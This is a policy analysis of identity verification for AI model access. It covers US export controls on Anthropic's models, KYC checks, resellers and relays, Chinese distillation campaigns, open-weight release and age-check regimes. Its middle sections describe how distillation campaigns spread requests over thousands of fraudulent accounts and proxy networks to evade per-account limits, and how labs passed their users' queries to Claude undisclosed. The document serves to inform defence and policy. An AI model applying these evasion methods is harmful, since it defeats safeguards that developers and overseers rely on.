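On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted certain "trusted partners" listed in an annex from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic could also use the model.

This largely removed the need for a nationality check. Anthropic only had to recognise the listed organisations, and each could decide which of its staff should have access. A Canadian engineer at a listed company could now use the more dangerous of the two models, while an American with a personal subscription still could not use the safer one. The government evidently treated a person's employer as a better sign of trustworthiness than their citizenship.

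Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. If it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an older model, Opus 4.8, handles it. Anthropic expected the classifier to flag more harmless requests than before during routine coding and debugging.

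According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic also committed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026). None of the reported conditions requires Anthropic to find out its users' nationality.

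### The legal basis and the objections to it

Lutnick's first letter was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Unlike those letters, which concerned specific counterparties, Lutnick's applied to every foreign person in the world.

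Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

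The most basic objection is that using a model may not count as receiving an export. Export law treats the "release" of controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who sends a prompt and receives an answer never sees the model's parameters, architecture or source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. BIS had also long held that remote use of cloud services was generally not an export. Congress was still considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control such use. The bill suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked that power.

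The government's best reply may be that if a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability by questioning it, a process called distillation, then access begins to resemble a transfer of the technology. The Harvard essay responds by comparing distillation to reverse engineering. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rule on releases to foreigners in the United States expressly excludes the running version. The regulation's wording makes this analogy hard to rebut, though distilling a model may be far more practical than reconstructing source code.

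Rozenshtein also considers whether a model's answer could itself be controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that explained how to build a tool for cyberattacks, for example, could qualify. This theory fits the government's fears better, but it would justify controls on dangerous answers rather than on all use. A ban on every foreign user would then make sense only if Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop such answers, which was the point in dispute.

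The regulation on military intelligence was also poorly suited to a worldwide ban. It concerns certain users in certain countries, and Legion's Canadian programmers fell into neither category. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported capabilities gave a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for a requirement covering every foreigner regardless of country or purpose.

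Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Commerce whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act prescribes for emerging technologies, and what evidence would persuade it to lift the controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one for the kind of letter that imposed the controls, S&P Global (2026) reports. He also said companies now knew that BIS had tools to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the voluntary process for sharing models with the government before release.

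No court settled these questions. Legion sued in Washington on 23 June, asking a judge to set the order aside and arguing that it exceeded the government's powers. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion also claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, on which it had built its product. Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. The government could therefore send a similar letter to another developer, which would again have to choose between obeying at once and risking prosecution to test the law. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls to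 evaluate users' nationality.

### Anthropic's document and selfie checks

Anthropic was already checking some users' identity when the order arrived. According to a May 2026 version of its support page, it asked for a physical government ID and a live selfie. Those checks would not have met the order's demands, because they covered only a few uses and Anthropic accepted driving licences.

A separate company, Persona Identities, carries out the check and stores the images. Anthropic can view the records when needed, such as to review an appeal, but says it does not copy the images to its own systems or use them to train models. TechCrunch (2026) reports that the data also includes a template of the user's facial geometry, which Illinois law protects as biometric data. It also reports that Anthropic keeps a record of the result, such as whether the user has reached a certain age.

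It is not entirely clear who has to go through these checks. Users may see a request when they try to use certain capabilities, during "routine platform integrity checks", or for other safety and compliance reasons. But Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic employee, described the June change to the privacy policy as an update to the appeals process that applied only to a "small subset of users" whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned. The Miami Herald points out that the company's wording is broader. Both descriptions may be accurate if Anthropic has reserved the right to check many more people than it currently does.

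The privacy terms on verification data took effect on 8 July and cover the consumer Free, Pro and Max plans. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* excludes the Team and Enterprise plans and the developer platform, which come under commercial terms. Businesses can still face a check, because the current support page has a separate procedure for organisations, in which a representative shows their own ID and provides the organisation's details. This identifies only the representative, who may not be the person who later uses the model.

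Users who fail can try again several times, with better lighting or another document, and then contact Anthropic through a form. Banned users have a separate appeal form. The support page lists common reasons for failure, such as blurred photos and expired documents, but gives no failure rate. Anthropic declined to tell TechCrunch how many users were in the "small subset". TechCrunch puts Anthropic's monthly users in the tens of millions. If Anthropic checked one in a thousand of 30 million users, and the process wrongly failed 3% of those checked, 900 people would need a person to correct the mistake.

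### OpenAI's organisation verification and limits on countries and owners

OpenAI introduced organisation verification for its API in April 2025 as a condition for using some of its most advanced models. It said a small minority of developers were breaking its usage policies. Someone at the organisation had to show a government ID from a country where OpenAI offered its API. At launch, one ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, and OpenAI warned that some organisations would not be eligible.

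Despite its name, this check mainly verifies a person, which gives OpenAI somebody to hold responsible. Because of the 90-day limit, a person who keeps getting banned can verify only about four new organisations a year with the same ID. The check doesn't establish who owns the organisation, and an employee's French passport is poor evidence of the nationality of the shareholders or of the colleagues who will share the API key.

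Developers also refuse service to whole countries. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published lists of places where they offer their services, and neither list included China. In July 2024 OpenAI began doing more to block API traffic from unsupported places. Checking a user's network address is usually enough to enforce such a rule, but a VPN can defeat the check, and the check misses a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore.

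Anthropic tried to close the second gap in September 2025. It barred companies controlled by owners in unsupported places, wherever the companies operated, including any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those places. The rule resembles the one for sanctioned owners and is just as hard to apply. It is feasible to trace the owners of a customer that spends a million dollars a year, but much less feasible for one that spends $50 a month.

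### Vetted access to cyber and biological capabilities

Developers offer some capabilities only to customers they have vetted, because the same knowledge can serve attackers and defenders. A hospital's security team and a criminal who wants to extort the hospital both need to find weaknesses in its software. They may send identical requests, so a classifier that checks only the text has to block both or allow both.

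Vetted access gives the classifier the missing information. A customer applies and explains its work, and the developer checks the customer's identity and how it will secure its access. If the developer approves the application, it marks the account, and its software applies looser filters to requests from that account. The developer can still monitor use and withdraw the approval.

For example, Anthropic's Mythos 5 is essentially Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, for a small group of partners. OpenAI set up a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Individuals could verify their identity to use its models for defensive security work, and businesses could apply on behalf of their teams. In August 2025, OpenAI announced that it would offer a less restricted version of GPT-5 to vetted customers in fields such as biodefence. A biology programme has to consider both the customer's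 identity and laboratory, because a genuine researcher with poor security can also do harm.

Governments have begun to influence who gets access to AI models. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI said it had limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the US government's request, and it shared the partners' names with the government. This avoided a shutdown, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it wasn't the process the company thought best. A firm left off such a list may not know why or whom to ask, and it has a commercial grievance if a competitor is on the list.

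### Checking everyone or only users of risky capabilities

Suppose a developer has 50 million users, of whom 50,000 want advanced cybersecurity help. An identity check costs $1 per person and wrongly fails 2% of honest people. If the developer checks everyone, it spends $50 million, wrongly turns away about a million people and leaves a contractor holding 50 million sets of identity documents. If it checks only the 50,000, it spends $50,000 and wrongly turns away 1,000. With the $50 million, it could instead spend $1,000 investigating each of the 50,000, enough to pay for a call to the user's employer and a thorough check of who owns the company.

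A smaller vetted group is also harder to infiltrate. If every user has passed the same quick check, a criminal can borrow or buy any of 50 million accounts. An account with special cyber access is much rarer, and its owner may lose their job for lending it.

The main weakness of checking only risky uses is that the developer has to recognise them. A jailbreak lets an unverified user put the model to a risky use without triggering the check, which is what the government feared in June. If the developer checked every user, it would have a name to go with a suspicious conversation and could make it harder for a banned user to return. This would help against careless offenders, but less against a foreign intelligence service, which can supply genuine documents or recruit somebody who has them.

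A check on risky capabilities also misses distillation, since each question may be harmless. A volume threshold would work better. The developer could leave ordinary users alone and investigate any account, or group of linked accounts, that sent an unusual number of requests, much as Egan and Heim proposed for customers who rent unusual amounts of computing power.

The case for checking only risky uses is stronger for cyber and biological risks, provided the classifiers work well. The government accepted a similar approach when it let foreigners use Fable 5 again after Anthropic had improved a classifier. But sanctions and ownership rules can forbid serving a customer at all, even for help with a spreadsheet, so a developer cannot comply with them by checking only its cybersecurity users. It can screen names and payment details across all its paying accounts, and ask for passports and shareholder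 registers only from customers who produce a match and from its largest customers.

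## API platforms, resellers and downloadable models

The account checks at Anthropic and OpenAI cover people and businesses that deal with the developer directly. Many users instead open an application whose maker buys access to the model from another company, which may itself buy it from someone else.

### How a user's identity drops out of a request

Suppose a pharmacist in Lyon subscribes to an app that summarises medical papers. The app maker buys access through a model marketplace, which offers many developers' models through one API and sends one bill. The marketplace buys this particular model from a cloud platform that hosts it. A question from the pharmacist then travels as follows:

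1. She logs in, and the app checks her password and subscription.
2. The app maker's server puts her question into a longer prompt and sends it to the marketplace with the app maker's API key.
3. The marketplace checks the key and the app maker's credit, then forwards the prompt to the cloud platform with a key of its own.
4. The cloud platform checks the marketplace's key, runs the model and adds the cost to the marketplace's bill.

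| Company | What arrives with the question | Whom that identifies |
|---|---|---|
| App maker | The pharmacist's login | The pharmacist, as far as the app maker has checked |
| Marketplace | The app maker's key and server address | The app maker |
| Cloud platform | The marketplace's key and server address | The marketplace |

Her identity is lost at the second step and the app maker's at the third, even though nobody has evaded anything. An API key is meant to show whom to bill, and European privacy law discourages the app maker from passing on her name without need. Her location is also lost, because each company sees only the network address of the previous company's server.

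The text of her question still reaches the model, but it is a poor guide to what an application does with the answers. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps on Claude. The studio told users they were meeting humans, but over two weeks in April at least 25,000 people chatted with its more than 4,700 AI personas. Its instructions to the model looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and the deception could not be seen in any individual exchange.

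An investigator can try to trace a request back to the user if the logs still exist. Suppose all three companies in the example keep request logs for 30 days, and the cloud platform notices a dangerous request after ten days. If the marketplace then takes three weeks to identify the app that sent it, the app maker will already have deleted the log entry that names the user.

### What the platforms record

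In *Beyond Training*, Ansari reviewed what four vendors' documentation said in May 2026 about their customers and logs. All four authenticate customers and can link requests to an account, but they differ in what else they keep.

| Platform | Customer identity | Request records |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Organisation account, with projects and keys | Abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default; some customers can exclude content or have nothing retained |
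| Google Vertex AI | Google Cloud account, with permissions for each project | Abuse monitoring for 90 days as standard; prompts and answers for 60 days on designated models, including Claude Fable and Mythos |
| AWS Bedrock | Amazon cloud account, with roles for its staff and software | Audit logs of calls to the service |
| Anthropic | Organisation account; ID documents and biometric data in defined circumstances | Logs linked to the account; Fable 5 data for 30 days |

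Google's 60-day rule applies regardless of what the model's developer does with its own logs. A model's host can therefore add a safeguard that the developer lacks, and an app maker who reads only the developer's policy will not know about it. However, the customer holds some of the most detailed records. If a Vertex customer turns on full logging of requests to another developer's model, the logs go into a database that the customer owns.

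Customers get higher usage limits mainly by spending more. OpenAI's paid tiers start at $5, $50, $100, $250 and $1,000, and Anthropic's limits rise from 50 requests a minute in the lowest tier to 4,000 in the highest. A payment history is some evidence that an account is not a throwaway, but it is not evidence of who owns the account.

Ansari describes all this as authenticated account identity, "not full regulatory KYC". Authentication shows that today's caller holds the same credentials as yesterday's. For KYC, a bank must also establish the customer's legal name from independent evidence, identify the owners, ask what the account is for, and keep checking the customer's activity against that answer. An API platform can skip most of these steps and still know which account sent each request.

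An API key passes authentication even if it was stolen or belongs to an account opened with a stolen card. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reported that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Each account must have presented valid credentials to get answers.

### Ways to carry a check downstream

If the app maker has checked the pharmacist, it could in principle pass the result along with her request. Developers and platforms most often attempt this by contract. They forbid certain users and uses, and their customers promise to apply the same terms to their own users. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, note that official terms of service prohibit reselling API keys. Such terms are useful against a company with a reputation to lose, but they do little to deter a seller that expects to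 lose its accounts anyway.

OpenAI and Anthropic also let an app maker attach a user identifier to each request, typically a hash of the user's account name. The model developer can then see which requests come from the same person and act against one abusive user instead of cancelling the key and cutting off everyone. But the identifier doesn't include age or nationality, and because the app maker chooses it, a dishonest reseller can give one customer many identifiers or assign the same one to many customers.

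A signed attribute token would be harder to fake. A verifier, such as a bank or an age-check company, would check the user once and sign a short statement, for example "over 18, valid until Friday, for use with this app". The app would attach this token to each request, and the marketplace and cloud platform would pass it on unchanged. As with the digital credentials used for age checks, the developer could confirm that nobody had altered the token, but would not learn the pharmacist's name.

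The token's weak point is that a reseller could attach one adult's token to every customer's requests, unless the user's own device also had to sign each request. Adding that signature would require changes at every company in the chain. The cryptography is routine, since websites already exchange signed statements of this kind when someone logs in to one site with an account from another, but for AI models the idea is still a proposal. Ansari considered a related idea, a signed record of who authorised an AI agent to do what, and left it out of the taxonomy because it had at most one academic source and none of the four vendors had a product for it. Anthropic and Google put signatures into API traffic, but these protect the model's own intermediate output from tampering and carry no information about the user.

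The remaining method is to audit the reseller. An auditor could inspect a sample of customer files, compare them with the traffic, and try to buy access under an invented name. The 2024 proposal for cloud resellers would have made American providers responsible for their foreign resellers' checks. No AI developer appears to publish the results of audits of its model resellers. Banks have more experience with overseeing another company's customer checks. Under international anti-money-laundering standards, a bank that lets another bank's customers use its accounts directly must satisfy itself that the other bank has checked those customers and can produce the records on request. This arrangement depends on both banks having licences that a regulator can withdraw. Resellers of AI models need no licence, and many do not identify themselves.

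### The market in resold access

Zhang and colleagues studied "shadow APIs", services that sell access to proprietary models through their own keys, ignore the developer's regional restrictions and do not document where their access comes from. In the code behind papers at two large AI conferences in 2024, they found 92 projects that called a language model's API, 21 of which used at least one shadow API. They then searched for the same addresses elsewhere and found 17 such services in 187 research papers. Individuals whose identities were unclear ran 15 of the 17, and only one service had a valid company registration. Four have since closed.

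Most of the papers' authors worked in places such as China, where developers do not sell access. Price also attracted them to resellers. Zhang and colleagues do not treat using resellers as misconduct in itself. Their sample is published research code, so it cannot show what share of all API traffic passes through resellers.

Buyers cannot tell which model is answering them. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 model endpoints at three of the services with a fingerprinting method, which infers a model's identity from its answers to chosen questions, and 11 failed. On a set of medical exam questions, a Gemini model scored 84% through Google's own API and about 37% through the shadow APIs that claimed to offer it. Some customers are paying to get around a ban but receiving a cheaper model that the ban didn't cover, so counts of resellers overstate how many people reach the restricted models.

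Team Cymru, a firm that analyses internet traffic, produced a larger count. It confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data, and later more than 80,000 (Markovic, 2026, *80,000 relay servers help users in China*). A relay, also known as a transfer station, pools accounts held with AI developers and issues its own keys to customers, so the developer sees only the relay. The first 10,867 relays were spread over 457 networks, none of which hosted more than about 11% of them, so pressure on any one hosting company would achieve little. The sellers of the underlying accounts exploit promotional offers and possibly use stolen credentials.

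These figures count servers, and a server may have one user or hundreds. More than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to 304 relays in one cluster in the United States. Seventeen relays sent traffic directly to Anthropic's API, uploading 58 times as much data as they downloaded. Team Cymru said this could be consistent with automated, large-scale querying, but it could not read the traffic. The ratio is weak evidence, because an ordinary coding assistant also uploads long files and the earlier conversation with each request and gets back a few lines.

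Pooling customers in one account can undermine safety checks. Anthropic found that an account created from a random email address was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a matter of days. One customer spent about an hour drafting a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, at a laboratory associated with a state. Anthropic's filters allowed the work because it could equally serve medicine. Whether to help depended on who was asking, which the account information didn't show. Anthropic concluded that filters alone cannot govern such borderline research and that it needs evidence about the account and the institution behind it.

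### Extraction through proxy networks

Chinese AI companies have used the same resale networks to copy American models by distillation. The campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February involved more than 16 million exchanges. A single proxy network ran over 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the extraction traffic with unrelated customers' requests. In September the company attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories and gave volumes for five of them:

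| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed | Fraudulent accounts reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in one of two main pools |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
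| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

Anthropic competes with all seven, and outsiders cannot check its attributions. In September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory that gives them some support, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names five of the seven and adds StepFun, but the agencies may have relied partly on the American companies' own data. The rise from 16 million exchanges to about 190 million also cannot be used to calculate a growth rate, because the periods differ and Anthropic may have become better at spotting the traffic.

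Limits on individual accounts did so little because the campaigns spread their requests across thousands of accounts. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 860 per account per day. Moonshot's ten-day operation sent almost 300,000 requests from 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day, which is no more than an ordinary user might send. Anthropic's lowest paid tier allows 50 requests a minute, so neither campaign needed to come near the limit.

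According to Anthropic, Moonshot also obscured who was using Claude by forwarding it questions from users of Moonshot's own Kimi models and presenting the replies as Kimi's. One user, who Anthropic believes was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data about a man the user was tracking. The user had not evaded any check and had no reason to think an American company was involved. DeepSeek did the same with some of its customers' questions, and data from a Russian defence agency reached Claude as a result.

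Some laboratories obtained Claude's answers without needing accounts with Anthropic. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, who had got them from applications and routing services that logged their users' chats. MiniMax used a shell company to set up a reseller, which Anthropic believes was meant to collect such transcripts. Even a perfect identity check on every user would not stop an intermediary from selling Claude's answers.

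### Detecting the networks and making the answers less useful

Each account looks ordinary on its own, so companies find useful signals by comparing many accounts. Anthropic lists shared payment methods, coordinated timing, and near-identical prompts sent from hundreds of accounts and aimed at the same narrow ability. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to look for heavy use relative to the subscription price, new accounts that go straight to maximum usage, and volumes more typical of a large enterprise. The agencies also want developers, cloud platforms and API aggregators to compare records, because the campaigns spread traffic over several routes and switch automatically when one company blocks them. Cloud providers face the same difficulty when a training run is split between five of them.

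Anthropic uses these signals to decide whose identity to check. Its systems can require verification if they detect signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and the company bans accounts that fail. But banned users can switch to other accounts. When Anthropic banned one of Alibaba's two account pools, the traffic quickly moved to the other.

Changes to the product, which don't depend on knowing who the user is, seem to have achieved more. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. The summary is less useful as training material, and newer safeguards make the original harder to recover. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that the company's new methods have cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%.

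According to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), the amount of reasoning text extracted fell to between a tenth and a hundredth of its earlier level. That figure doesn't cover final answers, which are also valuable, and Anthropic can measure only the extraction it detects. The safeguards can also block honest customers' requests. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) puts false positives at under 0.1%, but notes that the company can charge for a legitimate request that it blocks. At a rate of 0.1%, 100 million honest requests would produce 100,000 false positives.

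Better safeguards at one developer can also shift misuse to another. Zhipu tried to extract the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Fable model and gave up. Its staff then turned to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

### Copies that run without an account

A company can download an open-weight model once and run it for as long as it likes, without needing a relay. The hosting site can make people register, ask for their name and country, and refuse some of them. Google's cloud platform applies access controls to the open models that customers deploy there, as Ansari notes. But a check on downloads covers only the first recipient. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers only, and somebody posted a copy publicly about a week later. Most open-weight licences now let recipients share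 copies, so a model can spread without a leak.

Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own machine has no account with the developer, no API key and no entry in anyone's logs. They can also retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Ansari concludes that platform-based checks no longer work here, and that only controls on hardware remain.

The hardware needed to run a model depends on the model's size. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up 500 gigabytes, far more than a home computer can handle. Eight rented data centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each could hold it, and at $2 per chip-hour they would cost $16 an hour. Cloud KYC schemes aimed at large training runs would not cover such a customer. Smaller models run on a good laptop, with no cloud provider involved that could check the user.

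### What a delay of a few months is worth

Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculates that on 3 December the best downloadable model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. In cybersecurity the gap was six to seven months in October, according to the research group Epoch AI. Unless the gap widens, a check on a closed model can therefore delay a determined user's access to a given level of ability, but not for long.

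For cybersecurity, half a year can be valuable. Suppose that in January a developer gives only vetted defenders access to a model with a new ability to find software flaws. If downloadable models stay six months behind, attackers can get a comparable one around July, but they won't be able to exploit the flaws that defenders have fixed by then. Any flaw still unfixed in July is as dangerous as it would have been without identity checks.

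The delay is less useful against biological risks. A software company can send out a fix in days, but a new vaccine usually takes far longer than six months to develop, test and distribute. Vetting still reduces the number of people with access in the meantime, but it gives little lasting protection unless governments use that time to build up defences.

The capability gap between downloadable models and the best models hardly matters for age limits, because a companion chatbot does not need the best model. Models that anyone could download two years ago can keep up a romantic conversation. Inconvenience protects most teenagers from these copies, since they use whatever app is popular and easy to install. A duty on apps to check age can still cover these teenagers, even if the app maker runs an open-weight model on its own servers.

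Nationality rules meant to preserve an American lead do so for about three months, the time open models take to catch up with closed ones, and for less if the excluded country makes the best open models itself. A Chinese engineer whom Anthropic turns away can use Kimi, a Chinese open model. But sanctions forbid dealing with a party whether or not it can find a substitute, so a developer that refuses a sanctioned bank has complied even if the bank then downloads a model.

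The delay also depends on how well the account checks work. The NSA, CISA and FBI state that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. If that is right, the fraudulent accounts helped produce a model that people can use without an account.

### Whether to restrict release

The case for restricting the release of downloadable models is that release cannot be undone. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in a hosted model can add a filter or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did in June, but it cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Publication also undermines everyone else's checks, because investigating a customer's laboratory before allowing biology questions makes little sense if an equally capable model is free to download. A government could restrict only the most dangerous models by requiring tests for cyber and biological abilities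 before publication. It could let developers offer models that failed only through an API until defences against those abilities were strong enough.

The strongest practical objection to restricting open-weight models is that the best ones come from China. A purely American restriction would remove models such as Amazon's Ergo, which Raschka places about six months behind the leading closed models, but leave Kimi available. Ansari cites work by Gomes that similarly concludes that restricting open-weight models without controls on hardware merely moves the risk elsewhere. An agreement that included China would meet this objection, though Chinese companies would have to give up one of their main attractions to foreign customers.

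A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' records to anyone, and its staff need not give identity documents to a contractor. Researchers can record exactly which open model they used, whereas those who bought access through shadow APIs cannot be sure which model they got. Running a local copy also avoids the risk that Xiaomi's customers faced when their conversations were replayed through Claude without their knowledge.

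These benefits come mostly from models well below the frontier, so delaying the few most dangerous models would preserve most of the benefits. The case for such a delay is reasonably good for biology, where the harm could be enormous and defences are slow, provided that developers in other countries accept it too. The case is poor for age checks, because a law that withheld a model from everyone because a 15-year-old might run it would restrict millions of adults and do nothing about the older copies already on people's computers.

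## What mandatory age checks on websites and social networks achieved

Legislators imposed age checks on websites and social networks before AI applications. Like a chatbot app, these services deal with the user directly and can block a person, a page or a single feature. The UK, Australia and more than 20 US states require the service itself to check ages, and regulators have published enough results to judge how that has worked.

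### Who must check, and how well

| | UK | Australia | US states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must check | Pornography sites, and services that let users post pornography or content promoting suicide, self-harm or eating disorders | Social networks, including Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube | Typically, sites where a third or more of the content is pornographic |
| What the check must achieve | "Highly effective" separation of adults from under-18s | "Reasonable steps" to keep under-16s from having accounts | In Texas, proof of age from an ID or from records such as mortgage or employment data |
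| Maximum penalty | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | A$49.5 million at the start | In Texas, $10,000 a day, plus up to $250,000 if minors get in |

The British duties began in January 2025 for sites that publish their own pornography and on 25 July 2025 for services where users post it. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) gives the regulator's four criteria for judging a check, which are technical accuracy, robustness, reliability and fairness. It lists seven methods that can meet the standard, and a service can use another method if it can show that the method works. A social network that bans all the content in the table doesn't have to check ages under this duty, and neither does a search engine.

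Australia's social media minimum age law took effect on 10 December 2025. It restricts accounts rather than viewing, so a 14-year-old can still watch YouTube without logging in. *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a March update from eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, says that no single test defines the reasonable steps platforms must take. eSafety looks at everything a platform has done, and if a case goes to court, the judges decide what was reasonable.

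Reports differ on the current maximum fine. Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*, described a June bill to raise it to A$99 million and let eSafety demand internal documents. InternetUA's *Австралія готує судові позови проти Facebook, TikTok та YouTube* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg story, says the government has since doubled the maximum to A$109.2 million. But ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026) still gave the maximum as A$49.5 million in November.

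According to Tech Policy Press' *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025), most of the US state laws apply only when pornography exceeds a set share of a site's content, typically one-third. A large social network can therefore carry a great deal of pornography without checking users' ages, as long as the share stays below that threshold.

### Compliance and traffic in Britain

Between July and December 2025, the 32 services that Ofcom questioned completed over 69 million age checks, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. One adult may account for several of these checks, because each site may require its own. All ten of the most popular pornography sites now check ages.

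Ofcom's *Online safety industry bulletin March 2026* (2026) reported that 77 of the top 100 pornography sites had age checks at the end of January and another 7 blocked British visitors. By June the figures were 64 and 10, so the number of sites that British visitors could enter without a check had risen from 16 to 26. Ofcom attributes this to sites without checks growing more popular and moving up into the top 100. Among the sites it examined, about 90% of the busier ones had checks, compared with no more than 25% of the quieter ones.

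The cost of the checks themselves is unlikely to explain much of this, since services that buy them from an outside company pay a median of about 6 pence per check. Losing visitors is more expensive for sites funded by advertising, and these sites may gain visitors by ignoring the law. Estimated daily visits to some 21,000 adult sites fell by about a third after July 2025. Ofcom also followed 58 pornography sites. Visits fell sharply at the 41 that had checks throughout the period after July. At the 17 that never introduced checks, visits stayed roughly level on average, though ten of these sites grew, including one that went from nearly 10,000 visitors a day to around 25,000.

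Fines are supposed to change that calculation. By July 2026 Ofcom had opened investigations into the providers of 88 adult sites and fined seven providers a total of about £4.4 million, with individual fines from £50,000 to £1.35 million. Of the 88 sites, 73% had since added checks or blocked British visitors. That is a good result, but 88 is a small share of 21,000, and new sites can appear faster than a regulator can complete an investigation.

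### What British children did

Ofcom used software to track device use by 701 children aged 8 to 14 for 28 days each, between October 2025 and March 2026. Eight per cent of them opened a pornography site. Half of those children opened only sites with age checks, while the other half, 4% of the sample, opened at least one site where they could probably see pornography. Nearly nine in ten visits lasted less than 30 seconds.

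Ofcom concludes that the presence of checks "acts as an effective deterrent" for these children. That is plausible, but the tracking data are weaker evidence for it than they seem. A visit counts after one second, so the 8% includes children who saw only an age gate. A child trying one site after another would also make short visits. One 14-year-old boy visited 15 pornography sites in 25 minutes, then spent a minute and a half on a page without a check.

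Ofcom also doesn't give a comparable percentage from before July 2025. Its before-and-after comparison covers only five children who visited pornography sites in both rounds of the study. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to 8, but four of the five visited more sites in the second round.

Search engines helped children find the open sites. Of the children who visited pornography sites, 62% had come straight from a search engine at least once. When Ofcom searched Google for general pornographic terms in May 2026, 33% of first-page results led to sites that neither checked ages nor blocked British visitors. A similar test of Bing in June found 54%, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Google and Microsoft have agreed to work with Ofcom on the problem.

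On social networks, the surveys show little improvement. In spring 2025, 70% of 11- to 17-year-olds recalled seeing harmful content in the previous four weeks. At the end of the year it was 73%, a difference that could easily be due to chance in samples of about 1,400 and 1,600. The share who had seen something that upset them fell from 29% to 24%. Age checks can prevent only some of this exposure, because a network can verify that a user is 13 and still show her a video about self-harm that its moderators missed.

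Some networks don't know how old their users are. Four of the nine that Ofcom examined rely mainly on inferring age from behaviour. For some networks, the number of users treated as children was consistently lower than Ofcom's estimate of how many children used the service. Part of the gap may come from children who browse without logging in, because only Ofcom's estimates include them. In July 2026 Ofcom opened a formal investigation into one platform's age checks, according to Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom warns that tougher action is needed on age assurance* (2026).

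Dating apps show that a badly configured check can achieve little. In May 2025, 12% of British internet users aged 15 to 17 visited at least one of the three largest dating apps. In December, five months after the duties began, the share was still 12%, and the average visitor spent between one and four hours on an app that month. The December figure comes from only 118 teenagers, so the survey could have missed a modest fall. The four dating services that Ofcom examined all estimated age from faces, but several had set no challenge age above 18, and two didn't test whether the camera was looking at a live person. The services have since begun to tighten their checks.

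### Accounts removed and kept in Australia

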